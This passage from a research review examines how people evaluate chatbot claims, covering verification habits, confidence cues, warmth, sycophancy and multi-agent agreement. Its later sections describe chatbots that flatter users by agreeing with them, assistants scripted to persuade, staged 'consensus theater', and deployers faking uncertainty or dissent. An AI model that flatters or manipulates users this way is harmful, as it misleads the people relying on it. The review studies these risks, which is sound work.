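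People can also commit to an answer before seeing the AI's, which researchers call cognitive forcing. According to the review of earlier work in *AI Watchdog* (2026), this reduces overreliance more dependably than showing people the AI's explanation, at least in one-off decisions. Explanations can even make people accept more wrong answers. In five studies with 731 people, explanations reduced overreliance only when checking the AI's answer took less effort than solving the problem. But three versions of cognitive forcing failed to reduce the AI's influence on 373 people judging whether psychiatric patients would become violent.

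There is also reason to doubt that forming a view first would work against a persuasive chatbot. In the conspiracy experiments and in those by Jones and colleagues, people committed to an answer before the conversation began, and the chatbots still changed many of their minds. The experiments didn't compare them with people who hadn't committed, so forming a view first may still have helped a little.

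### Do conversations with AI teach people to judge for themselves?

Accurate chatbots could prepare people for misleading ones by teaching them to recognise weak evidence. Rani, Danry and colleagues (2026), in *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation but Build No Lasting Discernment*, looked for such learning over a month. In three phases, 67 people judged whether news headlines with pictures were real or fake, then discussed them with GPT-4o, which could search the web. When participants were wrong, the chatbot tried to persuade them of the right answer. Afterwards, they judged new items without help.

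The chatbot improved accuracy by 21% on the items it discussed. When people judged new items alone after the conversation, their accuracy was 15.3% lower in the fourth week than at the start, and it fell most for fake items.

This is good evidence that people didn't learn much, but weaker evidence that the chatbot made them worse at judging the items. Everyone in the study used it, so the decline could also reflect boredom or harder items in the later phases. Each test included only four new items. When people judged items alone before talking to the chatbot, their accuracy did not change significantly over the month.

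The result also comes from conversations in which the chatbot gave people the answer and the evidence for it, so they didn't have to work out what was wrong with an item themselves. Rani and colleagues cite other research in which teaching people to recognise common fallacies did make them better at spotting fake news. A chatbot could teach in the same way, but it would have to be designed to make people practise, by asking them to find the flaw before revealing it.

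## Does checking claims against knowledge and outside evidence protect people?

People can see that a chatbot's reasons support its conclusion and still not know whether those reasons are true. To find out, they have to compare the reasons with their own knowledge or with outside evidence. Comparing a claim with their own beliefs takes so little effort that people do it without deciding to. Looking for outside evidence takes time, and many people don't bother.

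### What happens when a claim clashes with a belief

Nobody can compare a new claim with everything they know. Sperber and colleagues argue that people don't need to, because understanding a sentence already brings a few related beliefs to mind. Suppose a chatbot tells you that the last train home from a concert leaves at 23:10. To work out whether you can catch it, you think about when the concert ends and how far away the station is. You may also remember catching a train at midnight last month. Because you were already thinking about trains, noticing the conflict takes almost no extra effort.

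You then have to resolve the conflict between the chatbot's claim and your own belief. If you don't think much of the chatbot, you can reject the claim. If you trust the chatbot and your memory is vague, you can drop your belief about the midnight train. If you are confident in both, you have to lose some confidence in one of them. Perhaps the timetable has changed, or the chatbot is unreliable about trains. Sperber's group expect people to make the smallest change that removes the conflict, and to think about it consciously only when no option is clearly best.

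Checking a claim against what you know works only if the right belief comes to mind. If you don't think of the midnight train, you won't notice a conflict. Speakers, honest or not, can also win over a doubtful listener by mentioning something the listener already believes that fits the claim. The chatbot might add that many lines stop early on Sundays, which you know is true and which makes 23:10 sound right.

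### Do people believe first and check later?

According to one account, people start checking a claim while they are still working out what it means. Gilbert's experiments with Hopi words seemed to show that people believe a claim before they check it, but the effect disappeared when Hasson and colleagues used statements that mattered more to participants.

Sperber's group also suggest why Gilbert's distracted participants leaned towards "true". Someone forced to guess about a half-heard radio report on a sport they don't follow would probably say it was true, because somebody had asserted it. They could make that guess without having believed the report when they heard it.

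Sperber's group also find a gap in Gilbert's theory. If people check only when something seems suspicious, they must already be watching for suspicious things. The group suggest that two processes may run at the same time, one working out what would follow if the speaker were right and the other judging whether to trust the speaker. Distraction could interrupt either process.

More direct evidence comes from experiments by Tobias Richter and colleagues, which Kubsch summarises. Readers slowed down when claims contradicted what they knew, even when the task required them to ignore the contradiction. This suggests that readers automatically compare claims with what they know, a process Richter's group call validation.

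Gilbert and Richter may both have been right about the statements they used. Richter's readers knew enough to recognise the false claims. Gilbert's participants had no beliefs about what "Monishna" meant, so no statement about it could contradict what they knew. Chatbots' answers are often more like Gilbert's statements than Richter's, because someone who asks how a tax rule works usually doesn't already know.

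Slower reading also shows only that people registered a contradiction. They may still have accepted the claim.

### What the check misses

People can catch a false claim this way only if they know something that conflicts with it. Kubsch cites an audit in which doctors judged 5–13% of chatbots' answers to patients' medical questions unsafe. Most patients would not know enough to pick out those answers. A mistaken belief can be worse than no belief, because errors that agree with it seem right and corrections seem wrong.

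Relevant knowledge doesn't help people who fail to use it. Kubsch points to a 2024 experiment by Bastani and colleagues in which students practised with a chatbot that solved only about half the problems correctly. Its arithmetic errors lowered their practice scores as much as its logical errors did, although the arithmetic should have been far easier to check. The students seem to have copied the answers without reading them properly.

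The hardest errors to catch are those that resemble something true. For example, a chatbot might say that Asian elephants were the first animals other than primates shown to recognise themselves in a mirror. This is wrong, because researchers had reported the same ability in bottlenose dolphins five years before a study reported it in elephants. But the elephant study became more famous, so the wrong answer will seem right to anyone who vaguely remembers it.

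Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026), in *The Decision to Verify*, asked 199 people this and five similar questions, with a chatbot that was wrong half the time. When it was wrong, people who felt more familiar with the topic were less likely to answer correctly. The odds of a correct answer fell by about a third with each standard deviation increase in familiarity. Average familiarity was only about 2 on a seven-point scale, so the result is very little evidence about experts. People also rated their familiarity after answering, so some may have felt they knew the topic because the chatbot's answer had sounded right.

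### Plausible claims make their source look reliable

A chatbot can earn trust by saying things people know to be true, but also by saying things that merely sound plausible. The Bovens and Hartmann model shows how much. As before, *h* and *r* are the probabilities you first gave to the claim being true and the chatbot being reliable, and *a* is the chance that an unreliable chatbot would make the claim either way. After hearing the claim, the probability that the chatbot is reliable should be

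*rh* ÷ [*h*(*r* + (1 − *r*)*a*) + (1 − *h*)(1 − *r*)*a*]

The numerator is the chance that the chatbot is reliable and the claim is true, and the denominator is the same as in the earlier formula for belief. The odds that the chatbot is reliable are multiplied by *h* ÷ *a*. With *r* = 0.2 and *a* = 0.5, a claim you thought 90% likely raises the chance that the chatbot is reliable to 0.31, and a claim you thought 30% likely lowers it to 0.13.

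In this calculation, a falsehood that you find 90% likely raises your trust as much as a truth that you find 90% likely. After four such claims, if they are independent, your estimate of the chatbot's reliability rises from 0.20 to 0.72. If it then tells you something you thought only 30% likely, your belief in that claim should rise to 73%, compared with 39% if the chatbot had said it first. A chatbot that agrees with your misconceptions can therefore gain enough trust to convince you of new ones.

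However, *a* = 0.5 is too generous to chatbots, because what language models make up usually sounds plausible. If an unreliable chatbot would make a plausible claim 90% of the time, then *h* ÷ *a* is 1, and hearing the claim should not change your trust.

Looking up a surprising claim and finding it true is much better evidence that a chatbot is reliable. If an unreliable chatbot had only a 10% chance of making that claim, the odds that the chatbot is reliable go up tenfold, and the probability rises from 0.20 to 0.71. People deciding whether to trust a chatbot would therefore learn more from looking up one surprising claim than from reading ten that sound right.

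### Does intellectual humility help?

Some people may be better than others at rejecting claims that don't hold up. In *Intellectual Humility as a Cognitive Filter for AI-Generated Health Misinformation*, Rządeczka, Wodziński and colleagues (2026) studied intellectual humility, recognising that one's own views may be wrong. They asked 99 students at a Polish university how much they agreed with statements such as "My sources of health information may not be the best". Each student then read one of three conversations, all written by GPT-4, in which an AI assistant recommends exercise for mental health.

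One conversation was accurate. Another contained unsupported claims, such as that exercise "detoxifies the brain". The most extreme was largely invented and included the claim that contracting muscles generate electromagnetic fields that realign neural pathways.

| Conversation | Average credibility (1–7) | Correlation between humility and credibility |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 5.30 | −0.04 |
| Moderately pseudoscientific | 3.73 | −0.39 |
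| Strongly pseudoscientific | 3.36 | −0.46 |

The students clearly noticed something wrong with the pseudoscience, although even the claims about electromagnetic muscles scored only a little below the midpoint of the scale. As the model above predicts, they trusted the source of the accurate conversation more than that of the moderately pseudoscientific one. The difference in trust between the accurate and strongly pseudoscientific conversations was not statistically significant. Students who realised that an AI was involved found the conversations no less credible than those who thought both speakers were human.

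Humbler students gave lower ratings to the pseudoscience but not to the accurate advice, which is how a filter would work. The evidence is thin, though. Only 33 students read each conversation, and the correlation between humility and ratings did not differ significantly between the accurate and strongly pseudoscientific conversations (p = 0.074). A regression that combined both pseudoscientific groups did find a significant difference (p = 0.002), but Rządeczka and colleagues call the result suggestive.

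The researchers didn't measure how much students knew about health or science, so the humbler students may also have known more. Students can also easily call themselves humble. Over 70% gave the highest possible rating to their openness to new information, yet about 60% preferred sources that confirmed what they already believed.

The researchers recommend that health chatbots state how good the evidence for each claim is and separate established findings from new research. That would give readers without medical knowledge something to check a claim against, but the experiment didn't test this. The researchers also conclude that people can't tell mild from extreme pseudoscience, but with 33 students per group, the experiment could easily have missed a modest difference.

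### Knowing when to look harder

Nobody has time to investigate everything a chatbot tells them, so people have to choose which claims to check. Kubsch argues for calibrated vigilance, which means scrutinizing a claim more closely the less reliable it is likely to be. The paper's example is a student who asks a chatbot why a dropped ball bounces a little lower each time. The table shows three answers the chatbot might give.

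| Answer | How it compares with what the student knows | What a calibrated student does |
|---|---|---|
| Some of the ball's energy becomes heat and sound when it deforms against the floor | It fits | Accepts it |
| Each bounce uses up some of the ball's energy | It conflicts with the conservation of energy | Rejects it |
| By the work–energy theorem, gravity does negative work as the ball rises, so some of its energy dissipates | It neither clearly fits nor clearly conflicts | Looks harder |

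The answer about gravity is wrong because an object regains on the way down all the energy it lost to gravity on the way up. A student might know this but not think of it, because the technical wording brings other things to mind.

Kubsch separates the automatic check from the disposition to act on it. A student may sense that the gravity answer doesn't quite fit but accept it anyway because it sounds expert. More physics lessons wouldn't necessarily help this student, who already knew enough to be uneasy. A student who looks harder and still can't find the flaw should leave the question open and take it to a teacher, a textbook or another source.

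By this standard, people can be perfectly calibrated and still believe false claims. If nothing a reader knows contradicts a false claim, they can accept it and still have used their knowledge well. Calibrated vigilance describes how well people use what they know, so it can't make up for knowledge they lack.

Checking is also hard to measure. A questionnaire can record what people remember usually doing, but someone who never thought to check has nothing to remember. Having people evaluate a text prompts the checking that the test is supposed to measure. A fairer test would have people work with a chatbot that occasionally makes confident mistakes, without warning them, and count how many mistakes they catch. Kubsch predicts that vigilant people would catch more than less vigilant people who are equally knowledgeable and engaged in the task. If they didn't, a simpler theory based on engagement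 would be enough.

Kubsch suggests that students should judge the chatbot's claims themselves from the start. At first, prompts would point out which claims deserve a second look, and teachers would gradually withdraw these prompts. Software that determines when to interrupt students protects them only while they use it. Asking the chatbot to check its own work isn't a full solution either, because somebody still has to judge the new answer.

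### How often do people question a chatbot's answers?

In 2023, a US federal court sanctioned lawyers who had submitted court decisions an AI system had invented. The lawyers could have looked the cases up. In *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, Biswas and Lin (2026) studied how often ordinary users question what a chatbot tells them, using conversations that people shared publicly or agreed to have recorded.

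The researchers paired chatbots' answers with the user's next message, which gave them 489,283 pairs. In 368,644 of these, the chatbot had made a checkable claim or recommendation and the user's reply engaged with it. Based on an AI model's sorting of these replies, users asked for evidence or confirmation, or disputed the answer, in 28.7% of cases and carried on without doing so in the rest.

Only 1.33% of the same answers contained an explicit web address, while 31.9% appealed to research, experts, reports or some other authority. The software that detected these appeals was wrong about a third of the time in a small check, so the true figure may be closer to 21%, still about 16 times the share with an address. An answer that begins "According to the agency's official notice" sounds easy to check, but without a link the user still has to find the notice.

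Both figures have limitations. The 28.7% may understate checking, because a user who confirmed the answer in another browser tab and then carried on would count as accepting it. But it also includes people who only asked "Are you sure?", which relies on the same system that may have made the mistake. The saved conversations may also leave out links that users saw on screen, since only 0.5% of the saved answers from Perplexity, an AI search engine known for citing its sources, contained a web address.

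How often users questioned answers also varied widely between conversations. In the most sceptical tenth of conversations with at least five relevant exchanges, users questioned at least 71% of answers. These highly sceptical conversations were more common when people wanted technical help (14.0%) or information (12.4%) than when they wanted help with writing (5.2%). The higher rate for technical help fits the evidence on feedback, since code that crashes gives people an obvious reason to complain.

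Users questioned answers with web addresses more often than answers without them. Links might encourage people to look more closely, but sceptical users may also be the ones who ask for links.

Biswas and Lin recommend that designers and auditors count real sources separately from mentions of authority. Otherwise a company could make its chatbot look more transparent by having it refer to experts more often. They also say that users who ask for evidence need a source for the particular claim, while users who offer a correction need the chatbot to reconsider its answer.

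### When web search is one click away

Even without links, people can look things up. The experiment by Yazan and colleagues made this easy. Each of the six multiple-choice questions appeared with an answer from a chatbot based on GPT-4.1 and a button that opened a Google search for the question. Participants could also use any other website or chatbot, and a browser extension recorded which pages they visited.

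Most people either always checked or never did. Of the 199 participants, 82 visited websites other than AI tools on all six questions, and 63 never visited any. Whether the chatbot was right had no detectable effect on whether people checked. They were more likely to check if they thought the question was hard for a chatbot, but their own habits mattered far more.

People who trusted chatbots less were more likely to check elsewhere. They did better than trusting people when the chatbot was wrong and worse when it was right. Across all the questions, trust made no detectable difference to accuracy. Distrust seems to have made people less likely to accept the chatbot's answers, whether right or wrong, even though they checked more. However, the researchers measured trust after the task, so some people may have trusted chatbots less because they had just caught one making mistakes.

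The number of ordinary websites people visited didn't predict accuracy either. One possible reason is that the researchers chose questions with conflicting answers online. For example, many sources suggest that French Guiana is the country with the most forest per person, but it is a territory of France, and the correct answer at the time was Suriname. People may also have opened more pages when they were struggling, which would hide any benefit. A search would probably help more with simpler facts, such as a museum's opening hours.

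Yazan and colleagues suspect that people looked for one page that agreed with the chatbot and then stopped. This is a guess, because the extension didn't record what anyone read. Searching also doesn't help much if it leads people to more of the same misinformation. Yazan and colleagues cite five experiments by Aslett and colleagues in which searching online made people 18–22% more likely to rate false or misleading news articles as true.

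People's odds of answering correctly were about eight times as high when the chatbot was right as when it was wrong. Some of this reliance is sensible, since correct answers are useful. Because everyone could search, the experiment can't show how much searching reduced reliance. Yazan's group describe an earlier study by Kim and colleagues that comes closer to measuring this. When people answered medical questions, web search made them less likely to agree blindly with an AI and improved their accuracy, but they still did worse than people who had no AI.

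Yazan and colleagues suggest consulting a second AI tool, because people who did this more often were more accurate. But these people were no more accurate on the questions where they used such tools more than usual, so their advantage may come from other traits of people who consult several tools. A second AI could also repeat the first one's mistake if both rely on the same misleading page.

Knowing about chatbots looked more useful. People who were familiar with terms such as "hallucination" and "large language model" did better when the chatbot was wrong and not detectably worse when it was right. They didn't check more often, so they may have been better at judging what they read. This is only a correlation, but of the factors in the study, this knowledge came closest to filtering out the chatbot's errors.

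A search button alone is therefore a weak safeguard, because people who never check claims won't press it. A chatbot could instead point to the detail most likely to be wrong, such as whether French Guiana counts as a country. Nobody in this experiment received that kind of help.

### Putting the evidence beside the answer

Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026), in *Show me the evidence*, made checking easier still. They asked 208 people to consider eight claims from fact-checking websites, each with an AI's verdict of true or false. The same page showed two documents the AI had used, and participants could click to read their text. About two-thirds also saw a written explanation that quoted from the documents. Participants had up to five minutes to decide whether to use the AI's verdict or "do more research".

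One claim was that a windmill could spin until it fell apart without generating as much energy as it took to build. The AI judged it false. One of the documents explained that the claim came from a quotation taken out of context. The original passage said that a badly placed windmill might never generate that much energy, but that one on a good site could do so in three years or less.

Sixty-four percent of participants opened both evidence documents for every claim, and only three people never opened any. In earlier studies that linked to outside pages, 10% to 28% of people clicked the links. The tasks were different, so the comparison is rough, but not having to visit another website probably made people more likely to open the evidence.

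With the evidence documents in front of them, participants in Warren and colleagues' study used the AI's verdict 73.4% of the time when it was right and 35.7% when it was wrong. They could evidently tell good verdicts from bad ones to some extent, but it is unclear how much the documents helped, because the study had no group without them. Participants used wrong verdicts this often even though they could choose "do more research" without having to do the research or find the right answer.

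Written explanations made people read less. Among those who saw one, 55–57% opened every document, compared with 83% of those who didn't. But people who saw an explanation were not detectably more likely to accept a wrong verdict, perhaps because the explanations quoted the relevant passages, which made mistakes easier to spot. One participant reported finding "errors in the AI's logic" this way.

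People with less trust in the AI said they used the evidence more, though the correlation was modest (−0.29). In both this experiment and the one with web search, distrust was associated with more checking. Whether checking improves people's judgement probably depends on how good the evidence is and how easily they can see how it relates to the claim.

The documents in this experiment were unusually easy to use because the researchers had removed the source names and told participants to treat the documents as reasonably reliable. Many participants still wanted to know who had written them. Some tried to guess from the format and language, and treated statistics as a sign of a respectable source. But a chatbot can easily produce statistics, and it can also choose passages that favour one side. Designers who show evidence beside an answer should therefore say who wrote the evidence and let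 people open the whole document.

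## Do confidence, warmth and other social cues help people judge a chatbot?

When people can't check a claim, they often judge it by how the speaker says it. A builder who says "you can definitely take that wall out" is more convincing than one who says "it's probably fine". Confidence can be a reasonable guide, because the first builder has more to lose by being wrong.

*Confidence as an expression of commitment*, by Vullioud, Clément and colleagues, explains why a speaker's confidence is informative. Speakers who sound sure commit themselves to what they say. Listeners believe them more readily, but trust them less afterwards if the claim turns out to be false. Speakers who care about their reputation should therefore save confidence for claims they have good reason to believe. In the group's experiments, people were more likely to follow a confident adviser than an unconfident one who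 gave the same advice. When the advice proved bad, they trusted the confident adviser less than the unconfident one. The confident adviser also lost more trust than an adviser whom people had followed for their competence.

### When overconfidence costs people their standing

Tenney, Meikle and colleagues (2019), in *Is Overconfidence a Social Liability?*, found that the penalty for overconfidence depends on how people show their confidence. They asked 444 people to choose one of two candidates as a partner for guessing emotions from photographs. Both candidates had already done a practice round. Participants' average score with their partner would affect their chance of winning $50.

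Some participants read statements from the candidates. One wrote, "I'm confident that I did excellent in the Practice Round", and the other expected a below-average score. The rest watched videos in which neither candidate mentioned the test. One spread his arms over the chairs beside him and spoke boldly, while the other hunched forward and spoke softly. The researchers then revealed that both candidates had scored below average.

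| How the candidate showed confidence | Chose him before learning the scores | Chose him afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| In words | 68% | 40% |
| In posture and voice | 69% | 67% |

Tenney and colleagues attribute the difference to plausible deniability. The man who boasted had made a claim that his score disproved, but the man who sprawled had said nothing about the test. In a later experiment, people did lose standing for confident body language when it was clearly tied to a claim that could turn out to be false.

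Listeners also consider what evidence a speaker had. Pozzi and Mazzarella (2023), in *Speaker trustworthiness*, give the example of a witness who confidently mistakes someone for their identical twin. Their experiments suggest that people forgive a confident mistake if the speaker had strong evidence, and lose trust in a confident speaker who was right by luck.

### What changes with a chatbot

A chatbot usually conveys confidence through fluent, assured prose, much as a person might through posture, and seldom states how sure it is. When it makes a mistake, the company can point to its standing notice that the chatbot can be wrong. More importantly, as Kubsch argues, a chatbot doesn't risk its reputation by being wrong, as a person does. Its developer has a reputation to protect, but that depends on millions of answers, so one confident mistake about a train time will hardly affect it.

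In *The AI Cognitive Trojan Horse*, Maynard (2026) hypothesizes that a chatbot's fluency, helpfulness and lack of obvious self-interest are "honest non-signals", real features that don't carry the information they would carry in a person. Someone who speaks fluently about tax law has usually studied it, but a language model is just as fluent when it is making things up. People have learned to ignore advertising slogans because they can see that slogans take little effort to produce and that the advertiser wants their money. They may not be as wary of a chatbot's careful answer to their own question, because it looks as if it took effort.

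Maynard suggests that these features may make people less vigilant. Training that rewards agreeable answers could have the same effect, and so could the habit of asking a chatbot whether an argument is good, because the chatbot then does the evaluating. Maynard acknowledges that the hypothesis is untested, and expects people to stay vigilant when someone has warned them, when they know the subject, or when they are comparing the chatbot with other sources. The experiments in which warnings about a chatbot's intent halved its political influence are consistent with the first of these exceptions.

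The conspiracy experiments count against a strong version of the hypothesis, because an equally friendly chatbot lost most of its effect when it had to persuade without facts. But every version of that chatbot was fluent, so the experiments can't show how well the same facts would have worked in clumsy prose. Fluency could still affect whether people believe a chatbot's factual claims when they can't check them. To test this, researchers would have to keep the arguments the same and change only how the chatbot expresses them.

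### Warmth and personal references

Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang (2026) tested warmth and personalisation in *Personalized to Persuade*. They told 407 people in Britain about a fictional city, Harborview, that was planning a flood barrier. Experts recommended setting money aside for the project's risks, which would leave less for other public services. Participants decided whether to approve this budget and rated their confidence in the experts from 0 to 100. They then questioned an assistant based on GPT-5.4, which was instructed to use a fixed set of arguments to claim that the experts were exaggerating. Afterwards, participants answered both questions again.

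The warm version of the assistant praised participants' questions ("Great question") and used emojis. The personalised version explained the arguments with analogies from each participant's job, studies or hobbies. A third version did both, and a fourth did neither.

The plain assistant persuaded people most. Adding only warmth or only personalisation made it about 7 points less effective at lowering people's confidence in the experts. The version with both did not differ detectably from the plain one. Neither feature detectably changed how much people trusted the assistant or what they decided. In every version, 54% to 60% of people who had first approved the budget later rejected it, while only 9.5% of those who had first rejected it later approved it.

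The drop in persuasion is less certain than the lack of any benefit. Personalised answers were about 21 words longer, and both warmth and personalisation made the text easier to read. When Yazan and colleagues adjusted for length and readability, the separate effects of the two features were no longer statistically significant. Praise and tailoring may have looked like a sales tactic, or emojis may have made the assistant seem less competent, but the researchers didn't test either explanation. The experiment also can't show whether these cues affect how well people tell right answers from wrong ones, because neither the experts nor the assistant had the right answer. It involved a single conversation about an imaginary city, so it is weak evidence of how someone who has confided in the same chatbot for a year would respond.

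Maynard also speculates that sophisticated users may be more vulnerable because they use AI more and are confident they would notice a problem. Participants who said they knew more about AI trusted the assistant's competence less but were more likely to follow it. However, in the web-search experiment by the same three researchers, people who knew AI terms did better when the chatbot was wrong. Knowing about AI may help people spot factual errors without making them any harder to sway on matters of opinion.

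### Praise and agreement

Flattery can mean praising people or telling them they are right. The warm assistant praised people but didn't tell them they were right, and it gained neither trust nor influence. The praise came with greetings and emojis, so the experiment can't isolate its effect.

Agreement is probably the more serious problem. Maynard cites research by Sharma and colleagues in which people sometimes preferred a well-written answer that agreed with the user over a correct one. Developers train chatbots partly on such preferences, which can make the chatbots agree too readily. In the experiment on warning labels for these chatbots, the labels changed how people saw the chatbot but not how much it influenced them.

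Agreement from a flattering chatbot is weak evidence that you are right. Suppose you are 70% sure of an answer and a chatbot confirms it. If the chatbot is honest and confirms 90% of right answers and 10% of wrong ones, your confidence should rise to 95%. If it is flattering and confirms 95% of right answers and 80% of wrong ones, your confidence should rise only to 73%. The reply is the same in both cases, so you can't tell from it how much to believe it. Asking about an answer you know to be wrong would tell you more about which kind of chatbot you are using.

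*Multi-Agent Consensus as a Cognitive Bias Trigger in Human-AI Interaction* (Lee and Lee, 2026) describes an experiment with groups of chatbots in which some participants dismissed the chatbots that supported them as "yes-men" and took more notice of the one that disagreed. This finding comes from some participants' comments, so it doesn't show how common the reaction is.

### Stated confidence and doubt

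A chatbot could imitate the useful part of human confidence by stating how sure it is of each answer. To test how people respond to this, Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026), in *When Should I Trust This?*, showed each of 5,151 American adults one screenshot of a chatbot answering a question about a houseplant, a physics problem or the dose of a blood pressure drug. Half the possible answers were wrong, such as the advice to water a snake plant every day. Many participants also saw a sign of high or low confidence, which the researchers assigned regardless of whether the answer was right.

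On a five-point scale, people rated the accuracy of answers labelled high-confidence at 3.77 on average and those labelled low-confidence at 3.62, although the labels had no connection to whether the answers were right. Right and wrong answers also averaged 3.77 and 3.62, so the labels affected people's judgement as much as the truth did. A high-confidence label raised ratings of right and wrong answers about equally, so it didn't help people tell them apart. Accurate labels would have helped, but only slightly, because the difference in ratings was 0.15 points.

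Learning whether the answer was right changed people's trust far more. Trust rose by 0.45 points after a right answer and fell by 1.42 after a wrong one. It also fell further, on average, when the chatbot had appeared confident. People may have been penalizing the chatbot for overconfidence, as they do with each other, or they may only have withdrawn the small amount of trust that the label had added. The study measured impressions of a screenshot, so it can't show whether people would have acted on the answer.

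Confidence scores are hard to use partly because people disagree about what they mean. Warren and colleagues interviewed eight AI users aged 16 to 29. Some took a percentage as the chance that the answer was right, and others as the share of the answer that was right. One assumed that a confident chatbot had already checked its answer, so they wouldn't need to check it themselves.

In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) measured how much 192 people relied on an AI when answering eight hard medical questions. The AI was right on four of them. One group saw no sign of uncertainty. Another saw one score for the whole answer, a third saw a diagram with a score for each step of the reasoning, and a fourth saw highlighting on the words the AI was least sure of. Everyone could open links or search the web.

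| What people saw | Agreed with the AI when it was right | Agreed when it was wrong | Final answers correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| No uncertainty | 83% | 52% | 66% |
| One score | 77% | 55% | 62% |
| A score for each step | 82% | 52% | 65% |
| Highlighted words | 89% | 57% | 65% |

None of the displays improved accuracy or changed people's confidence in the AI's answers. Highlighting made people agree with the AI slightly more, whether it was right or wrong. Perhaps most worrying, people who saw the diagram opened links on about 32% of questions, compared with 56% in the group that saw no uncertainty display. They seem to have treated the diagram as a substitute for checking.

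The researchers used typical uncertainty scores, which are often too confident, so better scores might have worked better. Wording also matters. Villavicencio and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which "I'm not sure, but..." reduced reliance on wrong answers more effectively than "there is an uncertainty, but...". According to Yazan and colleagues, first-person doubts also lowered people's trust in the system and their agreement with its answers. "I'm not sure, but..." is therefore one of the few cues that changed both trust and reliance, perhaps because it sounds like a speaker declining to commit, which listeners are used to interpreting.

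Lower trust doesn't always lead to lower reliance. *PaperTrail* (2026) tested a tool that shows which of an AI's claims about research papers have evidence behind them. The 26 participants trusted the AI less when they used the tool, but their reliance on the AI didn't change significantly.

### Several voices that agree

People also consider what others think. In Solomon Asch's experiments, everyone else in the room gave the same wrong answer about something the participant could plainly see. Participants then went along with the group in 37% of trials on average.

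Following a majority can be sensible. Suppose three advisers each answer yes-or-no questions correctly 70% of the time, and their mistakes are independent. If you have no view of your own and all three agree, the chance that they are right is

0.7³ ÷ (0.7³ + 0.3³) ≈ 0.93

Suppose three advisers answer a yes-or-no question independently, and each is right 70% of the time. If they split two to one, the majority is right 70% of the time, no more often than a single adviser. If all three agree, they are right about 93% of the time. But three copies of the same chatbot will make the same mistakes, so they may still be right only 70% of the time when they all agree. On screen, their agreement looks the same as agreement between independent advisers.

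Lee and Lee had 127 people in Britain and the United States discuss factual statements and questions of value with three GPT-4o chatbots in a group chat. On factual statements, people changed their opinions fastest and furthest when all three chatbots opposed them, and their confidence also rose quickly. The effect was smallest and slowest when one chatbot opposed them and the other two took their side. On questions of value, the differences were smaller and less consistent.

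Lee and Lee attribute this to the pattern of agreement, regardless of what the chatbots said. The design doesn't fully support that conclusion, because people facing three opponents also heard more arguments against their view and none for it. The chatbots took sides according to the participant's opinion, so the experiment shows how agreement affects belief change, but not how it affects discernment. Agreement could also backfire, because some participants suspected coordinated pressure when the chatbots sounded repetitive or scripted, and held on to their opinions.

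In *More Isn't Always Better* (Tsuchiya and Baba, 2026), 348 participants answered questions with known answers, such as whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year. They received advice from one, three or five AI models, each of which was right 70% of the time. Participants were more accurate with three advisers than with one, but five brought no further gain. When the advisers largely agreed, people relied on them too much. A single dissenter reduced the pressure to conform, while wide disagreement confused people. The number of advisers therefore affected accuracy as well as reliance, perhaps because these advisers, unlike copies of one chatbot, made different mistakes.

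Agreement within a group may also lead people to adopt a phrase they first rejected because they thought an AI wrote it. In *AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups* (2026), participants resisted wording they thought came from an AI but were drawn to wording close to what the group was already using. As the share of AI agents grew, the agents' wording became more uniform and participants were drawn more strongly to the group's wording.

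A conversation may sway people who only watch it. *When AI Gets Persuaded, Humans Follow* (2025) describes an experiment by Kaneko and colleagues in which people's liking for a topic changed more when they watched a robot persuade another agent than when the robot targeted them directly. A company or campaign could stage such a scene cheaply. Lee and Lee call staged agreement "consensus theater".

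### Could better cues protect people?

Accurate statements of uncertainty would be most useful for deciding what to check. Suppose a chatbot gives 100 answers and marks 60 as 95% certain and 40 as 60% certain. If both figures are correct, about 3 answers in the first group and 16 in the second will be wrong. Someone who checks only the 40 less certain answers will find about 16 of the 19 mistakes, compared with about 8 from checking 40 answers at random.

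Confidence scores help people much less when they can't check the answers, because a score doesn't show which of the doubtful answers are wrong. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) gives this as the reason confidence scores in earlier research aligned people's trust with the AI's accuracy but didn't improve their decisions. The step-by-step diagram discouraged the checking that would have made the scores useful.

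There is somewhat better evidence that visible inconsistencies help people judge a chatbot's answers. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* summarises work by Kim and colleagues in which explanations made people rely more on both right and wrong answers, while sources and visible inconsistencies reduced reliance on wrong ones. But sources alone are not a reliable cue. Biswas and Lin point to research in which citations raised trust even when they barely supported the claim.

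Lee and Lee propose showing whether several chatbots share sources, tools or memory, and preventing a chatbot from changing its position just because the others have. Both ideas directly address the problem of copies, but Lee and Lee haven't tested them.

A chatbot's record of past errors is the closest substitute for a human reputation. In experiments by Jones and colleagues, people used such a record when they saw it build up through feedback. Learning an AI's error rate beforehand has also helped. Nobody seems to have tested showing a published record beside a chatbot's answers in everyday use. The record would need to cover the subject in question. It would also need to carry over when the company updates or renames the system, because otherwise a chatbot could lose a bad reputation much more easily than a person can.

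A deployer that wants to mislead people can fake most of these cues. It can instruct a chatbot to sound hesitant about trivial details and sure of the claim that matters, add a weak dissenter to a panel, or publish only its successes. Lee and Lee suggest that a system could present extreme arguments against the view its deployer wants to promote, so that users recoil and become more attached to that view. These cues are more reliable when someone outside the company can verify them.

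Another proposal is to name a person who takes responsibility for a claim, such as a pharmacist who has reviewed a chatbot's advice on drug interactions. Unlike the chatbot, the pharmacist could lose standing, and perhaps a licence, if the advice were wrong. Research on commitment between people supports the idea, but no experiment appears to have tested it with AI. A dishonest company could invent a pharmacist or put a real one's name on answers that nobody had read. Readers would therefore need a way to confirm that the person exists and reviewed that particular answer, which is feasible for a leaflet of standard advice but not for millions of live conversations.
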